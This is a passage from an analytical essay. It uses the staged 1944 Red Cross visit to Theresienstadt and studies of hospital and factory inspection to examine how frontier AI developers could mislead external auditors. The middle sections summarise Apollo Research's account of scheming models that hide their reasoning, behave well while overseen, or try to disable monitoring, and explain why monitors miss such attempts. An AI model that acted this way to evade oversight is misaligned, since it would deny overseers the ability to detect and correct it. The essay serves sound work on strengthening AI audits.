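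Inspecting hospitals without notice made no detectable difference to the results. Across 16,202 measurements, hospitals with notice fully met the standards 96.5% of the time and those without notice 96.0%. The estimated gap was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points worse without notice to 1.3 points better. Ehlers and colleagues had expected surprise visits to double the rate of failings from 5% to 10%. The interval rules out a gap that large, but not a smaller one that would still matter. Hospitals with notice fell short on 3.5% of measurements, so another 2.5 points would mean about 70% more problems found.

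I would not apply this null result to a site with a lot to hide. The trial's results stayed private and could not affect a hospital's accreditation, so managers who expected a survey had no formal reason to prepare for it. Ehlers and colleagues suggest that these managers may not have prepared, but could not confirm it. The hospitals were also good, so a surprise visit had little to expose. The trial is decent evidence that notice matters little when standards are high and nobody gains by making conditions look better than they are.

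Two weaker studies suggest the opposite. *Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods* (Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues, 2017), a review for Australia's health quality commission, describes a trial in which 20 healthcare organisations and seven general practices got two days' notice of a survey instead of the usual four months or a year. More of them fell below the accreditation threshold than in their previous surveys, mainly because of worse results on clinical care. But the trial had no randomised comparison group, the participants may have selected themselves, and the surveyors checked only some of the usual standards.

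The other study, published by Fiene in 1996, comes closest to the assumption behind the calculation. Inspectors paid surprise visits to a random sample of American childcare centres and compared the results with announced inspections from the previous six months. Centres that had done well with notice did about as well without it, while those that had done badly did even worse. Centres chosen for a low score would normally score a little better the next time by luck alone, which makes the decline more striking. Some of the weak centres may have deteriorated between inspections. Still, the gap between good and bad centres widened without notice, as it should if bad ones gain more from preparing.

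Hinchcliff and colleagues judged the evidence too thin for firm conclusions. They warned that somebody can tip off a site before a surprise visit, and that announced visits work better for standards that depend on paperwork hospitals must assemble. They suggested surprise follow-ups for organisations that do badly in an announced survey. Australia now requires short-notice assessment of every public and private hospital, for example with 48 hours' warning, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*.

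Unannounced inspections also have limits, because people change their behaviour once the inspectors arrive. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined admissions at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 for patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. It compared about 245,000 admissions during weeks of unannounced inspections with 1.46 million in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. In inspection weeks, 7.03% of patients died within 30 days of admission, against 7.21% in the other weeks, a difference of 0.12 percentage points after adjustment. At major teaching hospitals, the rate was 5.93% in inspection weeks and 6.41% in the other weeks.

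The drop was small but probably not due to chance, since it was larger than 99.5% of the changes that Barnett and colleagues got when they shuffled the survey dates. They found no significant change in the infections and safety measures they tracked. Miller's *Under Scrutiny* reports their explanation that staff were more vigilant in general because they were being watched. The study included no announced surveys, so it cannot show whether surprise inspections work better than announced ones. It does suggest that even a surprise inspector sees hospital staff behaving somewhat better than usual.

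Nuclear inspectors work with shorter notice than most hospital surveyors. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that many states have signed with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors can ask for access with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for another inspection. Nobody has run a nuclear counterpart to the Danish trial, but one well-known case provides some evidence of what preparation can achieve. In 2003 Iran made the agency wait months to take samples at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, and altered the building in the meantime. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. A more thorough clean-up would have left nothing to report, so this case cannot show how often such efforts fail. It does show an advantage in looking for traces that are hard to remove rather than conditions that are easy to improve.

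### Why notice alone does not explain 1944

Palmieri points out that the ICRC announced all its visits. In prisoner-of-war camps it made up for this by insisting on private interviews with prisoners, which Rossel did not get at Theresienstadt. An announced inspection can still work if it includes a source of evidence that the inspected party cannot prepare.

The German Red Cross visit of June 1943 also suggests that time to prepare mattered. The SS presumably knew about that visit in advance too, and it had already renamed the ghetto and opened the bank. If the museum is right that the delegation told colleagues in Switzerland about harsh conditions, those preparations were not enough to hide them. The main building work and the deportations of May 1944 came later. The two visits also differed in other ways, including who the visitors were and whom they answered to, so comparing them cannot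 isolate the effect of the extra year.

The SS benefited more from being able to postpone the Red Cross visit than from advance notice of it. Notice alone would have given them a fixed deadline for their preparations. According to holocaust.cz, Himmler approved the visit to Theresienstadt when the town was ready for it. This made the inspection very easy to pass, because the SS could delay it until they expected to pass.

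### What an AI developer could prepare

A frontier AI developer that expected evaluators in a few weeks could write the safety documents it should already have had, or tidy up the ones that looked bad. It could brief the staff whom the evaluators were likely to meet and arrange for others to be away that week. It could also pause a risky experiment, put a stricter filter on a model or remove an internal AI agent's permissions, then reverse these changes after the visit. Some of the changes would be real improvements while they lasted, as the later curfew at Theresienstadt was.

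Records from before the company knew about the visit are harder to fake. They include timestamped logs of what a model did, the company's code history, and records of which computers ran which jobs. An invented training log has to match the code that existed that day, the saved checkpoints, staff messages and the bill for computing power. Each extra record that has to match makes forgery harder and gives the evaluator another chance to find a contradiction.

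But these records are only as reliable as the controls against altering them. In Git, the most widely used system for tracking changes to code, a user can set the date on a change and rewrite the history. Someone with an earlier copy can detect the rewriting, but an evaluator who sees only the company's current copy may not be able to. The same is true of a log that the company's administrators can edit. The visitors to Theresienstadt likewise had nothing to compare Eppstein's manipulated statistics with. Evaluators can trust a company's records more when an outsider, such as a cloud provider, holds a copy, or when the evaluators picked the sample themselves.

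Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend several measures of this kind for the most demanding audits, including random samples of logs and rewards for employees who reveal undisclosed computing. They also recommend compute accounting, which means tracking a company's computing power closely enough to tell whether it ran anything large that it did not disclose. A company can leave a secret model out of every document, but training one takes a lot of hardware for a long time. However, compute accounting is technically hard, and Brundage and colleagues expect less demanding audits to take the company's word about its computing.

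### The AI Assurance Levels

Their paper sorts audits by how much deception they could withstand. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) begin with a short audit of one system and end with continuous verification of a whole company. As Brundage and colleagues describe them:

| Level | Length | What auditors can use | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, selected documents, statements by the company, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
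| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper access to important systems, samples of logs, compute and decision records, interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, all relevant staff, any system or decision, continuous monitoring | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware, collusion among several parties |
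| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat, unknown flaws in long-used cryptography |

The levels show that a "bad site" can be either careless or deceptive. A careless company does little to hide its poor practices, so an AAL-2 audit should catch it fairly often. A deceptive company has prepared for the auditors, who at AAL-2 still assume that it is not actively deceiving them and that the areas they sampled are typical. A clean result can therefore be strong evidence against carelessness but almost no evidence against deception (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Theresienstadt was a case of deception, while the hospital studies mostly concern ordinary carelessness.

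Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that auditors could already do AAL-1 audits and might be able to do AAL-2 audits by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought both might become possible in 2027 with enough investment. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost \$300,000–\$600,000 and that the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year. Frontier developers can easily afford this, so secrecy and immature technology look like bigger obstacles than price. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that do such assessments, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. These organisations may gain from a scheme that involves more auditing, but it also commits them to stating plainly what their cheaper audits cannot detect.

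The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. Unannounced inspections appear only at AAL-4, so a company that met the near-term goal would still know when its auditors were coming.

### Weeks or months inside

A showcase is much harder to keep up when an evaluator stays for months. A company can pause a risky project for an afternoon with almost no disruption, but pausing it for four months would set it back against its competitors. Over a long stay, staff also forget what they were supposed to say. Suppose the evaluator has an independent 5% chance of noticing the deception each working day. The deception would survive a one-day visit 95% of the time, but a six-week stay, about 30 working days, only 21% of the time. That is close to the 20% pass rate in the first calculation, where a pass was still informative.

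A longer inspection is more likely to expose a façade only if the evaluator has access to the places where it could slip. If the problem lies in a system outside the agreed scope, the daily chance of finding it may be zero, and another month adds nothing. The length of the OpenAI pilot is therefore a poor guide to its strength. Apollo Research's four months would be long enough for AAL-2, but Apollo's complaint concerns access. Transluce's six weeks on OpenAI's internal alignment tests are closer to AAL-1, at least in length.

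An observer living in Theresienstadt could also have missed the deportations, depending on the dates of the stay. One who arrived on 23 June 1944 and stayed for six weeks would have left on 4 August without seeing any. One who stayed for four months would have been there when the large transports resumed on 28 September, and would have seen most of the eleven trains unless the SS had waited for the observer to leave. In the previous year, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's chronology, no deportation trains left for seven months, between 2 February and 5 September, and there is no sign that the SS arranged this pause for visitors. An observer who spent those seven months in the town would have learned less about the deportations than one who spent an hour reading genuine transport lists from 1942.

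How long inspectors should stay depends on how often the things they need to check happen. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing major events such as releases and serious incidents when they occur, and monitoring fast-changing systems continuously. They warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, since a company can relax a filter or give a model a new tool after the auditors have finished. METR's work on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run fits this approach better than a fixed number of weeks would, because it is tied to a major event.

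Basing evaluators on site does not entirely eliminate advance notice either. An evaluator who can open any file at any time gives no warning of what they will look at next, but Transluce has to ask OpenAI before going beyond its agreed scope. OpenAI therefore learns what the assessors want to see before it decides whether to show them.

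## The route and the choice of what is shown

The visitors spent about eight hours in Theresienstadt, and the SS decided beforehand where they would go. According to holocaust.cz, the SS planned the visit in detail to avoid any slip that would reveal the deception, and checked the whole route several times. It ordered the prisoners to wear their best clothes that day and forbade war veterans and disabled people from coming out into the street. Palmieri writes that SS officials watched Rossel closely throughout and that he could not move around the town freely.

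### The tour

The tour began at the offices of the Jewish self-administration, where Eppstein welcomed the visitors with a speech. They then went to the steam laundry, a dining room, workers' living quarters, the bakers and the rooms for convalescent children. When they reached a social hall, children were performing an opera, as if by chance. They passed the school that had never held a lesson, and saw the lodgings of some of the Danes and of prominent prisoners. Holocaust.cz also lists stops at a pharmacy, a bank, a post office, a shop, a butcher's, a fire station, a spa and a surgery. The day included about sixteen stops and lunch, so the visitors had less than half an hour at each stop on average.

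A football match very likely took place, though the evidence for it is weaker. It does not appear on that list, but the US Holocaust Memorial Museum captions one of Rossel's photographs as a crowd "probably watching a soccer match", and football is among the subjects of the internal report on the visit.

Some of what the visitors saw was real, including the opera. The tour misled them mainly by showing too much of some things and too little of others. Half the stops were shops and public services, which made the place look like a town, and the lodgings on the route included those of the prisoners the SS treated best. No stop was an ordinary dormitory for the elderly, who had died there in huge numbers. The Danish officials' purpose narrowed the view further, because they had come to see the Danish prisoners, who made up less than 2% of the people in the ghetto. A visit to Danish lodgings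 would have seemed a natural part of the day even without any trickery.

### What the photographs can prove

Rossel's 38 photographs follow the visit step by step, which makes them good evidence of the route. But they show only what Rossel chose to photograph along a route the SS had picked. He could not photograph the disabled prisoners who had to stay indoors, or the 7,503 people who had been deported in May.

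Farré and Schubert use the photographs mainly to study how the ICRC worked and how the SS tried to control what the ICRC passed on. This seems the right use for them, because a picture of a healthy child shows only that at least one child was healthy. To judge how most children were doing, a viewer has to know how the photographer came to meet that child.

### When the host picks the sample

Selection bias is error that arises when the way a sample is chosen is related to what the observer wants to measure. Suppose a town has 100 dormitories, 30 decent and 70 squalid, and an inspector has time to see ten. If the host picks them, the inspector sees ten decent dormitories and may conclude that all 100 are decent. If the inspector draws ten at random from a complete list, three will be decent on average, and the chance that all ten are decent is about 1 in 576,000.

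If a host picks ten good dormitories to show, inspectors learn only that the town has at least ten. The host would give the same tour whether the town had exactly ten or 100, so the likelihood ratio between those two cases is 1. A longer tour helps only a little, since twenty good dormitories show only that there are at least twenty. Bad dormitories would be much more informative, because if the ones the host chose are squalid, the rest are probably no better.

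Random sampling has weaknesses too. The inspector needs a complete list to draw from, and the host usually keeps that list. A random sample can also easily miss rare problems. If only one of the 100 dormitories is squalid, a random ten will include it just 10% of the time. An inspector should therefore combine random draws with visits to places that look suspicious.

The inspector must also decide what to sample. Visiting ten random dormitories would probably have revealed the crowding in Theresienstadt, but not the deportations. Tracing ten people picked at random from a genuine register of arrivals would have worked much better. By June 1944 the SS had deported about 70,000 people and about 28,000 remained, so even if the inspector left out everyone who had died in the ghetto, about seven of the ten would have been gone. The SS could have made excuses for their absence, but Rossel could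 hardly have written, as he did, that nobody normally left.

### Which version of the model

An AI developer can choose which version of a model outsiders test, and the best-known example is Meta's release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Meta advertised that one of them, Maverick, had placed second on LMArena, a website that ranks models by having visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. Meta's announcement called it an "experimental chat version", but many readers missed this, and LMArena later said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. When LMArena ranked the released version, it came 32nd.

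Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the release of Llama 4. The paper argued that LMArena's practices let a few large developers try many versions and publish only the best result. This inflates scores even if all the variants are equally good, because some will score high by chance. If the scores of 27 equally good variants vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. In practice the variants also differ in quality, so part of a winning score may reflect real quality, but only that of the winning variant.

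LMArena disputed the study, saying that a developer who submits more models than its rivals does not treat them unfairly. That may be a fair answer to the rivals, but it doesn't help a reader who sees one score without knowing how many other models the developer tried.

LMArena changed its rules after the Llama 4 affair. In a bigger change since then, some outsiders now test models that companies have not released, as METR did for its risk report. Transluce will have at least one internal-only OpenAI model among the "handful" it can examine, although it may not publish results for that one. These arrangements make it harder for a company to show outsiders a flattering version of a model while its staff use another.

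The right version to test also depends on the question. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a commercial product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities therefore needs a version that does not refuse requests, while one studying what customers will experience needs the product on sale. The paper also recommends continued access to the same model after newer ones replace it, so that others can repeat the tests and developers cannot publish only their best runs.

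### Which stage of development

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains why testing the final checkpoint may come too late to catch scheming. Apollo uses "scheming" to mean an AI covertly pursuing goals its developers do not want while hiding its intentions or abilities from them.

Apollo argues that a scheming model can pass tests of the final checkpoint only if it meets two conditions. It must be able to judge when to misbehave well enough to avoid doing so obviously while its developers can oversee it. Its reasoning must also be too obscure for observers to predict what it would do in other circumstances. A model might meet both conditions by the end of training but not earlier. Signs of scheming could appear partway through and then vanish, either because the model stops spelling out its reasoning or because later training removes the signs but not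 the goal. An evaluator with access to earlier checkpoints might see those signs in time.

The company's repairs can make this worse. If its staff notice a model reasoning about how to trick its grader, they might train it on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it many times may select for models whose bad reasoning the staff cannot see. The final checkpoint could look the same whether the repairs removed the problem or only the evidence of it, much as the uncrowded streets of June 1944 did not show how the SS had thinned the crowds. Apollo therefore wants developers to share a record of what they noticed during training and how they responded, along with samples of the training data.

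Apollo acknowledged in July 2026 that nobody had yet seen a schemer of this kind emerge in practice, so nobody knew exactly what to test for, and that a model could hide its scheming at every stage. The argument for assessing models during training is still reasonably strong, because it requires only a fair chance that problems are easier to see earlier. Assessment during training also takes less of the developer's time than a final test, which can delay the release.

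OpenAI's practice of sharing early checkpoints, which it reported for o3 in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), partly achieves this, but evaluators cannot tell from a checkpoint what the company trained away to produce it. Evaluators' time can be as limited as their access. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

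The stages after release also matter. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes testing at intervals throughout a system's life, for example when a company adds web search or lets customers retrain the model. New software from other companies can also make an old model more capable. A test done before such a change doesn't cover the system people now use.

### Which runs and records

For its pilot, OpenAI also chose which parts of its work to open to METR. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, METR can sample the checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the records of the model's attempts at training and test tasks, and the records of monitoring for misbehaviour. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can adjust its searches and experiments as it learns more.

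OpenAI's choice of its largest training run is easy to defend. Size is a plain criterion that leaves little room for picking a well-behaved run, and the largest run is likely to matter a great deal. An inspector looking for the worst problems might well have asked for it. But a clean result would cover only that run, and a smaller run that produced a specialised agent could have different faults.

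Apollo's part of the pilot looks harder to complete. Apollo is to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI promised selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of how staff intervened in training, and the behaviours its monitors had flagged.

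A single attempt at subversion would refute the claim about internal use, but reviewing flagged cases could never confirm it, because the worrying attempts are the ones the monitors missed. To look for those, Apollo would need to sample ordinary, unflagged use. Its complaint about the narrowed pilot is therefore plausible, and researchers at Nightingale had the same worry, according to EconoTimes.

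Transluce will see a selection of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, its safety documentation and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs. How the transcripts are chosen matters more than how many there are. If 5% of them contained deception, a random sample of 59 would include at least one example 95% of the time, while 10,000 picked by the company might include none. There is no sign that OpenAI intends to choose dishonestly, but even innocent choices, such as leaving out runs that crashed or involved a confidential project, can skew a sample. Transluce has promised to publish what further access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so readers will at least be able to judge how far OpenAI chose the evidence.

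An assessor who works only from the company's own account has even less choice about what to examine. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the internal version of the August report. The reviewers had started before Anthropic gave another METR team access like an employee's, and they expected the terms of future reviews to differ. They still found enough wrong to call the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Expert readers can spot weak arguments in a company's report, but they have little chance of discovering a problem that it leaves out.

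### Secrets as a reason for limits

Companies have good reasons not to give outsiders full access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from frontier developers. An outsider could steal a model, reconstruct its abilities from its outputs, tamper with it, or learn how to get past its safeguards. Information could leak by accident, a hacker could steal an evaluator's login, and access could remain open after the work ends. Google supported the project, so it is no surprise that the paper treats companies' fears as serious, but the paper's aim is to make outside access workable.

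Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model gives to possible next words may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work with several companies could also accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels. With black-box access, the lowest level, evaluators can query a model and read its answers but receive little information about it. Grey-box access gives them a limited view of its internal workings and substantial information about it. White-box access, the highest level, lets them inspect all of its internals, retrain it and read detailed records of its development. Deeper access makes a model's faults harder to miss, but it does not reduce selection bias if the company still picks the model. Similarly, a visitor to Theresienstadt could have searched a Danish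 prisoner's room thoroughly and learned nothing about the next street.

### Deep access without leaks

Apollo distinguishes between secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, and secrets that fit in a few sentences, such as a clever change to an algorithm. A company can protect bulk data by having evaluators work on its own machines and limiting how much they can copy out. Evaluators can remember short secrets, so the company has to rely mostly on confidentiality agreements to protect them. Apollo notes that financial auditors and chip factories already handle rivals' secrets under similar rules.

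Its proposals for training data follow from this:

- The company and the evaluator find two checkpoints close together in training between which the model's behaviour changed markedly, and the company shares only the data from in between.
- They develop their methods on an old training run whose secrets have lost most of their value.
- The evaluator writes instructions for a grading model, and the company runs it over the data and returns only the scores.

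The last of these protects the company best but gives the least protection to the evaluator, who has to trust that the company ran the grader on all the data. Old runs are good for practice but may not contain the problems that appear in new ones.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a company that learns their test questions can train a model to pass them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that any workable system must protect both sides. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise look for ways to give remote evaluators more than black-box access while protecting their work and the company's data. One technical tool is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can run one party's test on another party's model without revealing either. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably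 need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large models, and that enclaves still require everyone to be online at once.

Ordinary safeguards for protecting secrets are available now. Charnock and colleagues mention temporary accounts, logs of every file an evaluator opens, on-site reading rooms and escorts. Rossel had escorts too, and an escort who guards secrets can also steer a visitor away from anything embarrassing. A rule against copying files out of the building protects secrets and still lets the evaluator look freely. Restricting which files the evaluator may open can also protect secrets, but it lets the company hide problems. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI on OpenAI's devices, which removes much of the danger of bulk copying, so OpenAI needs another reason to limit what they can read.

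A company could also let outsiders choose what to inspect without showing them everything. It could give evaluators a numbered list of all its training runs, with almost no details, and let them draw numbers at random. If 20 of 200 runs had a serious problem, a draw of 20 would include at least one of them 89% of the time, and the other 180 runs would stay private. The company would have to fix the list before the draw, and someone would have to check the list against the company's use of computing power to make sure no run was missing.

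## Witnesses who cannot speak freely

A visitor confined to a prepared route can still learn about the rest of a place from the people who live there. The SS tried to prevent this by choosing who would talk to the visitors and threatening others who might speak to them.

### Eppstein and the Danish prisoners

On the day of the visit, Paul Eppstein rode in a limousine with an SS officer posing as his driver. In a welcoming speech written by the SS, he described Theresienstadt as a normal country town. He also gave the visitors manipulated statistics, so they depended on one coerced man for most of what they could not see.

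Eppstein still had a black eye from a beating by Karl Rahm, the commandant. At some point he tried to warn Rossel by telling him there was "no way out" for the prisoners. The remark was brave but easy to misunderstand. Someone who had just heard that Theresienstadt was a permanent settlement could take it to mean that people stayed there, which is close to what Rossel wrote. If the two men had been alone, Rossel could have asked him what he meant.

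The day before the visit, the SS called the Danish prisoners to a roll call, told them how to behave and threatened to deport anyone who disobeyed. The last of the May deportation trains had left five weeks earlier, so the prisoners understood the threat. Two of the visitors were Danish officials, so these prisoners were the most likely in the ghetto to get a chance to speak.

The SS also controlled written testimony. In late May it dictated letters for Eppstein, his colleague Otto Zucker and other leaders to sign, then sent the letters to a Jewish aid committee in Budapest, whose head forwarded them abroad. In March it had made prisoners in the family camp at Auschwitz write postcards dated later that month, and most of the writers were dead by those dates.

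Accounts differ on whom the visitors could speak to. Palmieri, in his article for the ICRC, writes that Rossel could not talk to any inhabitant except Eppstein. Other accounts say that the visitors could talk to Danish prisoners and a few chosen representatives. Both may be right, since Palmieri is writing only about Rossel, and the Danish officials had reason to meet their own citizens. The threats also suggest that the SS expected some conversation. None of these accounts describes a private interview.

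A threatened witness would praise conditions whether they were good or terrible, so the praise is almost worthless as evidence, but a warning from the same witness is very valuable. Eppstein had every reason to keep quiet and nothing obvious to gain by inventing a danger, so his few unscripted words were probably the best evidence anyone offered Rossel that day.

### The rule the ICRC waived

Delegates visiting prisoner-of-war camps normally insisted on talking to prisoners with no guards present. The Geneva Convention of 1929 supported this practice by allowing representatives of the protecting power, the neutral state that looked after the prisoners' interests, to speak with prisoners, generally without witnesses. The convention did not cover civilians, so the ICRC had no treaty to cite at Theresienstadt.

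According to Palmieri, the ICRC normally treated interviews with prisoners as non-negotiable, because prisoners could describe what daily life was like when no delegate was there. A delegate who saw a full kitchen would still need a prisoner to tell him what had been in the soup the week before.

The ICRC gave up its best chance of learning about the deportations when it waived the rule. Almost any adult in the ghetto could have told Rossel about the May trains. Suppose he had spoken to ten prisoners, and each had a 1% chance of telling him the truth with an SS officer listening. The chance that at least one would have told him is about 10%. If privacy had raised each prisoner's chance to 10%, that figure would have been about 65%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the prisoners' decisions as independent, but it shows how private interviews can reveal the truth even if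 most witnesses are too afraid to tell it.

Privacy would not have made the prisoners safe, because the SS could have deported everyone Rossel spoke to without finding out who had said what. The prisoners knew this, and Rossel ignored it when he complained that nobody had slipped him a note.

The ICRC's standard conditions for visiting prisons today go some way towards solving the problem. Before it starts, it asks the authorities to agree that its delegates may:

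- see every detainee who falls within its mandate, and every place those detainees use;
- talk in private with detainees the delegates choose;
- record detainees' names, or check and complete the authorities' own list;
- come back as often as they wish.

Delegates help protect prisoners who talk to them by recording their names and making repeat visits. A delegate who has recorded a prisoner's name can ask to see that prisoner again, and the authorities know it. At Theresienstadt only the Danish prisoners had anything like this protection, because officials in Copenhagen knew who they were and kept asking about them.

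The Geneva Conventions of 1949 now provide for interviews without witnesses for both prisoners of war and interned civilians in wars between states. Elsewhere the ICRC still depends on the authorities' agreement, and it can lose access if it insists on its conditions. It stopped visiting prisons in Myanmar at the end of 2005, after the government demanded that members of a government-sponsored organisation accompany the delegates. Visits did not resume until 2013. This was a serious loss for prisoners, who went seven years without whatever help the delegates could have brought, but it also meant that the government had no Red Cross visit to advertise.

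### A certified factory in Karachi

Factory inspectors face a milder version of the same problem, because workers who talk may lose their jobs. On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions, including fire safety. RINA had left the inspection to a Pakistani subcontractor.

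That autumn, Pakistani federal investigators reported that locked exits and barred windows had trapped people inside. Investigators first suspected an electrical fault, but a later inquiry concluded that arsonists had started the fire after a failed extortion attempt, and in 2020 a Karachi court convicted two men of setting it. The arson does not explain why so many workers could not get out. Forensic Architecture, a research group in London, simulated the fire in 2018 for the survivors' lawsuit against the factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, and concluded that better fire precautions could have saved many lives.

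The evidence on testimony is weaker. Workers interviewed after the fire said that managers had known when inspectors were coming, had told staff what to say, and had threatened to dismiss anyone who said otherwise. A German court dismissed the suit against KiK in 2019 because the survivors had brought it too late, so it never ruled on conditions at the factory. The workers' account is believable because it explains how the factory could have passed inspection, but careless inspectors would also explain that, since the bars on the windows were visible without anyone's testimony.

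An inspector may well need a worker to tell them that a factory door which is open today is usually locked. The worker has to believe that the manager will not find out who mentioned it. Even a private interview in a factory office gives little assurance of this, because the manager can see who goes in and how long they stay. Labour groups therefore often prefer to meet workers away from the factory.

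### Whom evaluators may talk to

Staff at an AI developer risk less by talking than Eppstein, who risked his life, but they could lose their jobs and perhaps be sued. The company also decides much of what happens to them afterwards. Yet they can tell an evaluator things that are hard to find in files, such as which test everyone thinks is useless or which warning a manager ignored. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots".

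The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum asks for "candid" one-to-one conversations with staff, but it demands protection from retaliation only for the evaluators, not for the employees who talk to them. This gap is odd because an evaluator who loses access to one company may have other work, while an employee who loses a job over a conversation may also lose pay, shares and a career in a small field.

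OpenAI's pilot is more restrictive than the letter. According to NPR, OpenAI has approved certain employees in advance to talk to Apollo Research's team. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The terms Transluce published for its own pilot do not mention staff interviews.

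OpenAI's list of approved employees is not equivalent to the control of prisoners at Theresienstadt, and it sensibly steers assessors towards people who know the answer. But a worried employee may not be on the list. A junior engineer who thinks the approved experts have misunderstood a problem can raise it with Apollo only by letting OpenAI know about the conversation first. Many people in that position would stay quiet, and Apollo would never learn of their concerns.

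### OpenAI's attestation rule

A second restriction applies after the conversation. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, forbid it to publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI confirms the information in a formal statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

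Suppose an employee tells Apollo that staff saw a model trying to disable its monitoring and trained the behaviour away without recording it properly. Apollo first looks for evidence in the training records. If it finds enough, it can report the finding, subject to OpenAI's right to request redactions. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story, and OpenAI learns that somebody told Apollo. If only two of the approved employees worked on that training run, OpenAI has two people to suspect, even if Apollo names no one.

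The rule therefore works best when Apollo has broad access to records, but that is also when Apollo needs it least, because it could check most of what employees told it and would seldom need an attestation. With narrow access, Apollo has to ask OpenAI more often. In December, according to EconoTimes, Apollo's research chief Alex Meinke complained that OpenAI was limiting the pilot to a single part of the training of a single model. OpenAI called Apollo's complaint a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). If Meinke is right, Apollo will struggle to verify anything an employee says about the rest of OpenAI's work.

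OpenAI has a reasonable case for the rule. Employees misremember things, repeat rumours and often see only part of a project. A company also has difficulty answering an unnamed engineer's claim in public, particularly if the answer would reveal a secret. An attestation can catch honest mistakes before they spread. It can also be stronger evidence than the original conversation, because the company puts its name to it and would look very bad if it proved false. Managers may also be more willing to let employees talk if there is a known procedure for using what they say.

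But the rule doesn't ensure that true claims get published. OpenAI has an incentive to attest promptly to reassuring remarks and to hesitate over damaging ones. Suppose employees tell Apollo ten things it cannot verify, five reassuring and five worrying, and all ten are true. If OpenAI attests to all the reassuring claims and only one of the worrying ones, the report will include five reassuring claims and one worrying one. Readers would get the wrong impression even though every published claim was accurate.

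Apollo's right to disclose a refusal is a partial remedy. It gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse and lets Apollo tell readers that something is missing, but readers still cannot tell whether the refused claim was false, embarrassing or related to a trade secret. Apollo could make refusals more informative by publishing, as far as its terms allow, how many attestations it asked for, how many OpenAI granted, and roughly what the refused ones concerned.

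Financial auditing uses a similar device but handles refusals more strictly. Auditors ask managers to confirm important facts in a signed letter, which only supplements the auditors' other evidence. Under American auditing standards, if managers refuse to provide the letter, the auditors cannot give the company a clean opinion. An AI assessor could likewise withhold a favourable conclusion on any question where the company refused an attestation that the conclusion depended on. OpenAI could still keep the information secret, but it would not receive a favourable conclusion on that question.

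Confirmation could also come from someone other than the company's managers. An assessor might publish a claim once three employees had made it separately, though all three could be repeating the same rumour. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, is a better source of confirmation. It could question staff under its own authority and confirm a fact without telling managers who had raised it. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, so it is not really an outsider, but it has less reason than a project's managers to protect the project's reputation.

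### The three dismissals

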